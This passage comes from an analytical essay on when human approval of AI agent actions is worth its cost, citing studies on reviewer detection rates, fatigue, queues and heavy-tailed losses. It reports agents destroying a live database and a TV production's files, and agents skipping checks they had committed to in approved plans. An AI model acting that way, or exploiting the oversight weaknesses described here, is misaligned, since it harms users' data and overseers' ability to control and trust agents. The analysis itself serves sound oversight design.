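Approving a command is a different task from searching an image, so these rates may not carry over. But if reviewers also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, improving an agent reduces the value of review both by leaving fewer mistakes to catch and by lowering the share that reviewers catch. Suppose a better agent makes a tenth as many mistakes with bank details, and clerks, who now rarely see a forgery, catch 30% of them instead of 60%. The saving per review falls from $75 to $3.75. A company that assumed a constant detection rate would expect to save $7.50 and would keep reviewing at a loss.

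Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyze this as a shift in criterion, meaning that people who rarely find anything demand more evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute the misses to lapses of attention. Feedback about missed targets might correct a shifted criterion, while shorter sessions may help if the problem is attention.

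Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in an earlier study, and only one worked. That remedy was to mix in short bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether they had answered correctly. Having two people search together did not help. The bursts also raised the number of false alarms, so they are worthwhile only for some actions. For bank changes, each additional percentage point of detection is worth $1.25, and each additional point of false rejections costs about 50 cents. For refunds, the figures are 0.8 cents and 4.9 cents.

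Reviewers also defer to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

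The AI was simulated, and users might stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often. Still, an approval prompt puts a reviewer in much the same position, because she sees the agent's proposal before forming her own view. The company could instead have its clerk look up the supplier's account number before she sees the agent's version.

### How people check agents

In some studies people did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The user's requests called for 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those requests, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who approved each action separately stopped 59.6% of the actions that went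 beyond the requests and allowed 94.1% of the rest, so d was 59.6% and f was 5.9%.

More than a third of the actions were wrong, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Detection still varied widely by action. Only 12% of these participants stopped an unrequested call to the airport, while 79% stopped a public post about the trip. Some may have wanted the call, in which case the study counted their preference as a mistake.

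Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. The share of overreach that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

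Programmers miss subtle faults even when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the supplied tests. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The company would therefore learn little about d by asking reviewers how sure they are.

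Time spent was a better guide to whether participants caught the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though the repair itself may account for part of the difference. If careful review takes longer, raising d also raises c, so the company has to measure both under the same conditions.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and a different mix of tasks could explain part of the gap, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

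Knowing the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than others for six of seven types of action. The survey data is self-reported and doesn't measure how many dangerous actions got through.

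*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. A reviewer with her own money at stake might catch more than a paid participant, or she might be busier and catch less.

### The case for better prompts

A defender of human review could argue that many of these failures come from bad approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which even an attentive reviewer cannot judge from a one-line command.

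*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that most products use this least informative kind of prompt. Plans and side-by-side views of file changes give the reviewer much more to judge. Anthropic's usage data fit this argument, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently read the plans, but they may reject one because they want a different design, so the 39% isn't a detection rate.

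Giving reviewers a better display does not necessarily make their decisions more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user, so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged the agent's answers with both versions. They were right 73% of the time with the old version and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Correctly identifying a wrong answer took them 230 seconds with the new version, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new version, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

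People can also save their attention for the most important actions. Some of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) give blanket approval for routine work but keep certain tools, credentials and sensitive code off-limits. Anthropic similarly advises reviewing high-stakes production changes in person, and in March it described its check as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". The 13.6% figure came from people answering a stream of routine prompts. The study did not measure what an engineer catches when she spends ten minutes reviewing one deletion.

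### Testing the company's own clerks

The company can measure its own d by slipping forged test requests among real ones and cancelling any that a clerk approves. It can measure f by counting genuine changes that clerks reject. Twenty test requests could be enough. If the clerks caught 8 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between 19% and 64%. That whole range is above the 6.4% at which review starts to beat auto-approving bank changes, but below the two-thirds at which it starts to beat refusing them all. The company would then know that reading the email is not enough and that its clerks should call the supplier.

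The test would probably overstate the share of forgeries the clerks normally catch. Twenty forgeries spread over a year of 480 genuine requests would make forgeries about eight times as common as usual, and people detect a larger share of the things they see more often.

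## Allowing for delay, queues and tired reviewers

The company's $5 review cost is too low when requests wait for a busy clerk, so the threshold has to account for the queue.

### How quickly a queue grows

Suppose one clerk handles requests from all the company's agents. At four minutes per review, she can finish 15 an hour. If an average of 12 arrive each hour, she has time for all of them, with 12 minutes to spare. But requests don't arrive at even intervals, so some come in while she is still working on another.

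The simplest queueing model assumes random arrivals and review times that vary randomly around their average. The average time from request to answer, in hours, is then

1 / (reviews she can finish per hour − requests per hour)

With 12 requests an hour, this is 20 minutes. With 14, it is an hour. With 15, the queue keeps growing, because she never makes up the time she loses when no requests come in.

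Uneven review times make the wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula that accounts for this. At 12 requests an hour, the simple model gives a wait of 16 minutes before the clerk starts on a request. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the wait would be 8 minutes. If nine reviews in ten took 2 minutes and the tenth took 22, the average would still be 4 minutes, but the wait would be 26 minutes. In their model, errors the reviewer misses also return later as extra work for the same team, so hasty reviews can lengthen the queue.

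### Adding the delay to the review cost

The company counts $1 for the delay when a review takes four minutes, or 25 cents a minute. If this cost grows in proportion to the wait, a 20-minute wait costs $5 and a one-hour wait costs $15. Adding the $4 for the clerk's time brings the total review cost to $9 or $19.

Even this is too low, because each request also delays those behind it. In the simple model, an extra request adds a total of 15/(15 − requests per hour)² hours of waiting. At 14 requests an hour, that is 15 hours, one for the request itself and 14 spread over the others.

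| Requests per hour | Time from request to answer | Review cost, counting its own delay | Review cost, counting everyone's delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very few | 4 minutes | $5 | $5 |
| 7.5 | 8 minutes | $6 | $8 |
| 12 | 20 minutes | $9 | $29 |
| 14 | 60 minutes | $19 | $229 |

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) criticize earlier research for treating the cost of asking an expert as constant. They accept that assumption for crowdsourcing, where a company pays per task, but not for a fixed team such as a bank's fraud investigators, where the main drawback of adding a case is that it delays all the others.

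At $229 a review, the threshold for a change of bank details would be about 0.9%, even with a perfect reviewer. The agent's error probability is 0.5%, so the company would stop reviewing these changes. That would be a mistake if the clerk were spending most of her hour on less important requests. Removing a few of those would bring the cost per review back down, so the company has to decide which requests she should review.

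### Spending a fixed number of minutes

The company should rank its checks by the expected loss each one prevents per minute and work down the list until time runs out. Suppose the clerk still catches 60% of wrong actions and rejects 6% of good ones when she reads a request. Calling a supplier takes eight minutes but catches 90% of forgeries and stops no genuine changes. The managers have agreed to count a misdirected account statement as a $10,000 loss, and holding back a correct one costs nothing.

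| Check | Minutes | Loss prevented per check | Loss prevented per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion of a table | 4 | $59.40 | $14.85 |
| Bank details, with a call | 8 | $112.50 | $14.06 |
| Account statement | 4 | $12.00 | $3.00 |
| Refund flagged by the scoring model | 4 | $4.56 | $1.14 |
| Any other refund | 4 | Less than zero | Less than zero |

The figures subtract the cost of good actions that the clerk rejects. A call prevents almost twice as much loss as a deletion review but takes twice as long, so it ranks just below. Reviewing the unflagged refunds would increase losses even if the clerk were unpaid, because her wrong rejections would cost more than the mistakes she caught.

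With ten hours a month for reviews, she can check all four deletions, call about all 40 bank changes and spend the remaining 264 minutes on 66 statements. The last minute of review prevents $3 of loss. The review cost already includes $1.25 for that minute ($1 for her time and 25 cents for the delay), so the minute is worth $1.75 more than it costs, an excess economists call the shadow price of her time.

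The company can add the shadow price to c. A four-minute review then costs $5 plus $7, or $12. If 2% of $800 refunds are wrong, reviewing each one would prevent about $9.31 of loss on average. That justifies a cost of $5 but not $12, so the clerk would do more good by checking another statement.

The company can also use the shadow price to decide when to hire. If the clerk had only 200 minutes a month, she could check the deletions and call to verify about 23 bank changes. Another hour of her time would prevent about $844 of loss and cost $60 in wages. But if she has a paid hour with nothing else to do, a review costs only the $1 of delay, so the flagged refunds, which weren't worth reviewing at $5 each, now are.

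Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI-written answers in a similar way. They calculate an answer's review value by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and how much the error matters, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value selected nearly the same number of wrong answers, but about 43 of those selected by risk were correctable from the available evidence, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value.

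The test had no human reviewers, and the researchers assigned ease of correction by type of error. The second ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed because many of them were hard to correct. At an approval gate, the nearest equivalent to ease of correction is the detection rate, d. The company should therefore measure d for each kind of action, since reviewing dangerous actions that clerks can't recognize is a poor use of their time.

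Park and colleagues note that this kind of ranking doesn't always prevent the most loss when reviews differ in length. If the clerk has eight minutes left and follows the ranking, she checks a deletion first and then has time only for a statement. Those two reviews together prevent about $71 of loss, while one call would have prevented $112.50. This shortfall matters less when she has hours to fill.

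### A reviewer who gets tired

So far we have assumed that the clerk catches as much at the end of the day as at the beginning. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June 2026 study, drops that assumption. It uses 125 coding-agent actions, many chosen to be hard. The author labelled them all by hand, marking 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

Three simulated reviewers, each a language model with a different persona (cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance), then labelled the same actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Because the personas were meant to differ, the figure is a poor guide to how often real colleagues would disagree. But if the company's clerks disagree about which actions are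 wrong, its estimates of p, d and f will depend on whose labels it uses.

The study next simulates a reviewer who is perfect up to some capacity. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and 20% after 65.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
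| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything lets more dangerous actions through because it tires the reviewer with the actions that the automated guard considered least risky, few of which are dangerous. In the same simulation, deliberately overloading the reviewer made harmful actions more likely to get through, and sending fewer routine actions to review offered some protection.

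The author says the fatigue curve is an assumption, not fitted to any measurements of people. If tiredness had no effect, this otherwise perfect reviewer should review every action, so the best shares to review, 64% and 72%, depend on the curve as much as on the actions. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, so the model can't estimate the benefit of breaks. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, which is some evidence for the direction of the effect, but they started far below the simulated reviewer's perfect score.

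If the detection rate of the company's clerks did fall by two percentage points with each review, one extra refund review would cost $2.50 for every bank change the clerk reviewed later in the session, because each point of detection is worth $1.25 on a bank change. Reviewing bank changes first would avoid most of that cost.

Records from real work show a related pattern over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. From the first half of their reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Written comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

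Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this best. The agents may also have improved, which would make approving more sensible, but the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. It is also unclear whether the backlog caused the approvals, because the correlation between waiting time and approval was only 0.08 and could be due to chance.

### Several agents sharing one person

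Ranking by loss per minute fails when an agent might find the answer without the clerk, because it treats the value of each review as fixed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search past records, do work that doesn't need the answer, wait, or send a question to a person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

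Their main example has three tasks and a person who is always available. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can answer it.

| Tasks waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
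| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only tasks A and B, the person should answer A first, because it is urgent, while B's agent searches. Once task C is added, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for C. Answering A first would probably make both B and C wait. A score that each agent calculates from its own task alone can't produce this reversal, because neither A nor B has changed.

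A simple ranking is still optimal when only the person can answer, every answer takes equally long and the agents have no other work left. The person should start with the task whose delay causes the greatest loss. A company is close to this case if every change to bank details needs a phone call, but not if its agents can look up some of the numbers themselves.

Asking early helps when an agent has other work to do while it waits. In one example, the person is available half the time and the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails. An agent with one unit of other work left should ask at once if the person is available and work while they answer, or search if the person is away. This raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, so a well-run agent may ask more questions. Letting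 agents withdraw a question once they find the answer can also lower the total loss, even though the person ends up giving more answers.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once before asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Most of that reduction comes from each agent choosing sensibly between searching and asking. The policy's cost was only 1.1% lower than that of a policy that did this but ignored the other agents, although the difference grew to 12% with 48 tasks.

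They also tried the policies with real language-model agents and a scripted person. The saving over the policy that ignored other agents was 11% when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, and almost nothing when the person was always there. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, so the individual figures are rough. The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that no agent acts on a guess, so it leaves out the mistakes an approval gate is meant to stop.

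### More reviewers or a higher threshold

Suppose the clerk receives 14 requests an hour, many of them account statements. The company could hire a second clerk to share the queue, or raise the threshold so that three statements an hour go out without review.

| Policy | Time from request to answer | Delay cost per hour | Added cost per hour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 60 minutes | $210 | $0 | $210 |
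| Second clerk | 5 minutes | $18 | $60 in wages | $78 |
| Three fewer statements reviewed | 15 minutes | $41 | $36 in extra mistakes | $77 |

Either remedy cuts the cost by more than half. If the clerk had only bank changes to review, skipping three calls an hour would cost about $338, and hiring a second clerk would clearly be better. At 12 requests an hour, a second clerk would save only about $46 in delay costs, which is less than her wages, so hiring her would be worthwhile only if she had other work to do between reviews.

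The review threshold can rise as the queue grows. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study social networks, where posts far outnumber reviewers. Their rule sends a post to a person only if the loss this avoids is greater than the delay it adds, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. A fixed threshold sends too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when they are free. In their simulations, the rule did substantially better than policies that ignored the queue.

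If the queue is long because the agent has started making more mistakes, raising the threshold is dangerous. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that busy reviewers have good reason to check less "precisely when it would matter the most". Wang and Rachev prove that, in their model, the best threshold rises as the backlog grows but falls when the AI becomes less reliable. Past a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no threshold keeps both the errors and the queue under control.

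The company therefore has to find out why its queue is growing before it raises the threshold. The cause is harder to find with fewer reviews, because only reviewed actions show whether the agent was right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for using such partial and delayed feedback to learn how far to trust an AI's confidence. If the agent is failing, the company can pause it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

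Some requests still won't be answered in time. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, argues that a company must set its threshold and staffing together, and that a review is too slow if the wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. In Besanson's example, the system refuses a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager answers within ten minutes. With one clerk and 12 requests an hour, about 61% of answers would take more than ten minutes.

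Refusing is the right default for the company's bank changes, since it costs less on average ($49.75) than executing them unread. Compared with refusing, a call by the clerk now saves about $37, or $4.66 a minute, so calls still rank ahead of the statements. She should no longer review deletions, because leaving an old table in place costs about $10, while the wrong deletions she would miss cost $40 per review. Deletions can wait for an engineer who catches nearly all the wrong ones.

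### Fewer and better-timed requests

If the clerk loses five minutes of concentration to each interruption, reviewing three requests together once an hour saves $3.33 per request. But each request waits an extra half hour on average, which costs $7.50 at the company's usual rate. Hourly batches are worthwhile only for actions whose delay costs less than about 11 cents a minute, such as routine statements. *Calm Agent* (2026) likewise warns that an urgent decision may get stuck in a group of requests.

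If an agent asks for approval early, the review may not delay its action at all. For example, if a supplier emails new bank details three weeks before its next invoice is due, the agent can request approval that day and prepare the payment while it waits. However, the clerk may then check some changes that the supplier later withdraws.

A cap on questions protects the person's attention but can make the agent's work worse. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users, capping them at one to three questions per task. The cap cut a measure of user effort by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Making the models check each question against the user's earlier answers cut effort by another 13%. The cap did not apply to mandatory confirmations. A company should make the same exception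 for approvals, because an agent that has used up its questions would otherwise carry on without asking.

Reviewing a plan can replace many separate approvals if the person reads the plan and the agent follows it. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans or limiting their time on them. They then built a tool that highlights a plan's assumptions and lets the user comment on individual parts. Sixteen developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising a plan with the tool, compared with 8.2 minutes in the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Both figures include time the agent spent on revisions.

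If the clerk spent all that time, an 18-minute plan review would save time only by replacing at least five four-minute approvals. The developers felt more in control with the tool and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan. When agents carried out the plans without supervision, they did not follow 9 of the 51 commitments that the developers had added. Seven of the nine came from the ordinary plan modes, and most concerned tests or checks that the agent never ran. An approved plan to "call the supplier, then change the account" therefore still needs a control that blocks the change until someone has recorded the call.

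The company can also reduce the number of requests by limiting what the agent can damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that running Claude Code's commands in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The protection depends on the sandbox's limits being set correctly. Granting permission for a whole session also cuts prompts, but it doesn't reduce the harm the agent can do.

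## Handling rare, very large and irreversible harms

The company's figure of $200,000 for a wrong deletion is an average. When a few losses are far larger than the rest, the average can depend mainly on events nobody at the company has seen.

Suppose every wrong deletion costs at least $10,000, and that the losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with a few enormous values. The chance that a wrong deletion costs more than x dollars is then

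(10,000/x)^a

The number a is the tail exponent. Very large losses are more common when a is lower. The median loss is 10,000 × 2^(1/a). The mean is 10,000 × a/(a − 1) when a is above 1, and infinite when a is 1 or less.

| Tail exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Threshold (c/L) for a $5 review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | $15,900 | $30,000 | 0.017% |
| 1.05 | $19,400 | $210,000 | 0.0024% |
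| 1 | $20,000 | Infinite | 0 |

The medians are so close that an engineer who had seen a few typical accidents could not tell these cases apart. The means differ because of the heavy tail, where a few very large losses make up much of the average. With an exponent of 1.05, about 96% of wrong deletions cause losses below the mean.

The agent's error probability of 0.05% is above all three thresholds, so a $5 review by a perfect reviewer is worth its cost in every case. The exponent matters more for expensive checks. An hour-long check by an engineer, at $100 per deletion, is worth its cost only when the average harm is above $200,000. It is barely worth the money at an exponent of 1.05, and at 1.5 most of the money is wasted.

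At an exponent of 1, the threshold falls to zero and any check seems worth buying at any price. The company also can't use the formula to choose between a careful reviewer and a careless one, because both miss some wrong deletions and the expected loss stays infinite either way.

### Why past incidents cannot settle the average

At four deletions a month and one mistake in 2,000, the company would need more than 800 years to collect 20 incidents, and even 20 would be too few to estimate the mean loss reliably. If the true exponent were 1.05, there would be a 43% chance that all 20 cost less than the true mean, in which case their average would be too low. The uncertainty range for an exponent estimated from 20 incidents would typically run from about 0.6 to 1.5, which is consistent with both an infinite mean and a mean of $30,000.

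More than half of the $210,000 comes from losses of over $5 billion each. Fewer than one wrong deletion in a million would cause such a loss, and it would be more than a small company could lose.

Analysts often fill the gap with a lognormal distribution, whose tail is long but thinner than the Pareto's. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes fitting one to published median and 95th-percentile losses, and warns that the fit understates the extreme tail. The error can be large, since a lognormal with the same median and 95th percentile as the Pareto with exponent 1.05 has a mean of only about $47,000.

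Records of attacks are also biased. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that most attackers want money, so they tend to leave intact the shared systems everyone depends on. Attackers who want to destroy those systems are rare and barely appear in the records. More years of the same records would not correct this bias, because it comes from the attackers' motives, not the sample size.

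### How heavy the tails are in real data

The best recent evidence comes from cyber insurance. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organizations. They measured an event's size by its number of victims, weighted by year, because the claims did not show full economic losses.

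Their fit corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.74. An event ten times as large is only about 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold step in size adds more to the total than the step before it. If that pattern held for ever-larger events without limit, the mean would be infinite.

The plain power law may not hold for larger events, since a lognormal curve and a power law with a cutoff both fitted the data slightly better, though not significantly so. Extrapolations are also very uncertain: an event 100 times the size of the largest in the data would occur once every 206 years on average, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Henderson and colleagues suggest that people's reactions may limit the damage, as when companies switched off their computers during the NotPetya attack. The events in the data also struck many organizations at once, and losses from deletions inside one company may have a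 thinner tail.

Banks have measured losses from fraud, errors and system failures for longer. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (2026) cites an analysis of data that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gathered in 2002. The results for eight lines of business ranged from about 0.7 to 1.2 when converted to the exponent used here. The lowest estimate the paper cites for cyber losses is about 0.6. *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* (2025) also finds a very heavy tail in internal-fraud losses at the Italian bank UniCredit between 2005 and 2014. The company's losses could therefore realistically have an exponent near 1, although none of these data sets contains mistakes by AI agents.

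The evidence on very large, irreversible harms from AI agents is mostly individual reports. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season and months of work. If three editors at $60 an hour had to repeat four months of work, the labor would cost about $120,000, before any penalty for missing the release date.

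*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and a count of cases can't be used to estimate how heavy the tail of the loss distribution is.

### Whether extreme cases should decide everything

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails can make cost-benefit analysis of climate change unreliable. His paper *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compares two probability curves for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For at least 10°C, the thin-tailed curve gives less than one chance in a million, while the heavy-tailed Pareto curve gives 1.4%. An analyst who chose the thin-tailed curve would ignore a disaster that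 might dominate the decision under the Pareto curve.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" also accounts for uncertainty about the probability curve itself. Past data contain few extreme events, so analysts can't be sure of the curve's shape, and allowing for that uncertainty makes its tail heavier. Under certain assumptions about risk aversion, the theorem implies that society should pay an unlimited amount to avoid the worst outcomes. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the possible damage, but the answer then depends on the cap, and for climate change nobody knows where to set it.

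Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a heavy tail isn't enough to produce this result. In his simplified version, people must also be very averse to risk. He estimated tail exponents of about 2.3 to 4.5 from falls in national output between 1950 and 2007. At an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if the coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. He also objected that, under the theorem's assumptions, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit.

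Nordhaus illustrates a practical test with building codes. A planner first works out how far buildings should stand from a fault, considering only earthquakes likely to occur at least once a century. She then repeats the calculation, adding earthquakes expected once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000 years, and so on. She has a usable answer if the recommended distance levels off, but there is no best policy if it keeps growing.

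The company can run the same test by changing the ceiling on its loss. It can't lose more than it is worth, which sets a natural ceiling, and it may be able to impose a lower one. The table gives the average harm of a wrong deletion under each ceiling.

| Tail exponent | No ceiling | Ceiling of $10 million | Ceiling of $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | $30,000 | $29,400 | $23,700 |
| 1.05 | $210,000 | $68,400 | $31,700 |
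| 0.74 | Infinite | $203,300 | $41,500 |

A perfect $5 review is worth its cost in every case in the table, because every average is above the break-even harm of $10,000. Nordhaus is right in this case that the tail needn't prevent analysis. But with a ceiling of $10 million, the engineer's $100 check is worth its cost at an exponent of 0.74 and not at 1.05, so Weitzman's worry about arbitrary assumptions remains. A ceiling of $100,000 resolves it, because the check is then too expensive at all three exponents and the company doesn't need to know which is correct.

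Weitzman wrote that most real cost-benefit analyses have limited exposure to catastrophe. But a company's worth limits only its own loss from an agent's actions. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike cost many organizations an estimated $1.7 billion in total. If an agent can publish software to thousands of customers, the harm to them could be many times what the company could pay. The company should set a much higher ceiling on the estimated harm from such an agent, or require review before it publishes.

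### Paying to keep an option open

Irreversibility is a separate problem from the size of the loss. Even a small loss can justify waiting if the company can't undo the action and will soon know more.

Suppose the agent proposes deleting a large old database table. There is a 50% chance that the finance team still needs it, and the company will find out when it does its accounts at the end of the month. If the company deletes the table now and finance needs it, rebuilding and storing it will cost $200. Storing the existing table for the year costs $100, including $10 for the first month.

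| Choice | Finance needs the table | Finance doesn't need it | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete now | $200 | $0 | $100 |
| Keep for the year | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Wait a month, then decide | $100 | $10 | $55 |

If the company must decide today, deleting and keeping have the same expected cost. Waiting lowers the expected cost by $45, so even a risk-neutral company should be willing to pay up to that amount to wait, although the worst outcome costs only $200.

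Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed this idea in 1974. Economists call the $45 the quasi-option value. Their usual example is a piece of wild land that a developer can build on later but can't restore once it has been built on. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value as the difference between deciding after learning and deciding before it. In terms of costs after the first month, it is

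smallest expected cost − expected smallest cost

Without new information, the company's best choice after the first month is to keep the table for another $90. If the company first learns whether finance needs the table, it pays $90 if finance does and nothing if not, an average of $45, so the information saves $45 on average. This average saving can never be negative, because the company can always ignore what it learns.

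Waiting has value only if the company learns something in the meantime and can't freely undo the deletion. If the accounts revealed nothing, the company would face the same uncertainty at the end of the month. If it could restore the table for free, it should delete the table at once and restore it if finance complained. The expected cost of doing so would be $45, and waiting would waste $10.

The value of keeping the option open varies widely. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to spend a year learning more was worth over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

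Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about global warming, where damage accumulates while governments gather evidence. If an agent proposes cancelling a stolen password, a day's delay gives the thief another day to use it. The company should hold a deletion for review but let the cancellation proceed, since it can issue a new password later.

### Alternatives to the average

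A company that doesn't trust its estimate of the average can add a rule about large losses, or reduce the losses themselves.

| Method | What the company needs | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on the chance of a large loss | A loss limit and an estimate of how often losses exceed it | Any distinction between losses above the limit |
| Conditional value at risk | An estimate of the whole tail | A finite answer, if the tail is heavy enough |
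| Minimax | The worst outcome of each choice, but no probabilities | Most useful actions |
| Ban | A reliable way to recognize the action | The value of every good action of that kind |
| Limits on the harm | Backups, spending caps or delays that the agent can't override | Some money or speed on good actions too |

A cap might require that the chance of losing more than $1 million on a deletion be at most 1 in 100,000. With an exponent of 1.05, the chance is about 1 in 250,000, so the deletion can go ahead without review. With an exponent of 0.74, it is about 1 in 60,000, so the deletion needs review. The cap can be applied even when the mean loss is infinite, but it doesn't distinguish a loss of $2 million from one of $200 million. An agent that made 100,000 deletions a year, each just within the cap, would cause about one loss of more than $1 million a year, so the company should set a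 cap for a period as well as for each action.

Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst cases. The company could calculate it over the worst one in a thousand actions of each kind.

| Action | Average loss over all actions | Average loss in the worst 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | $0.80 | $40 |
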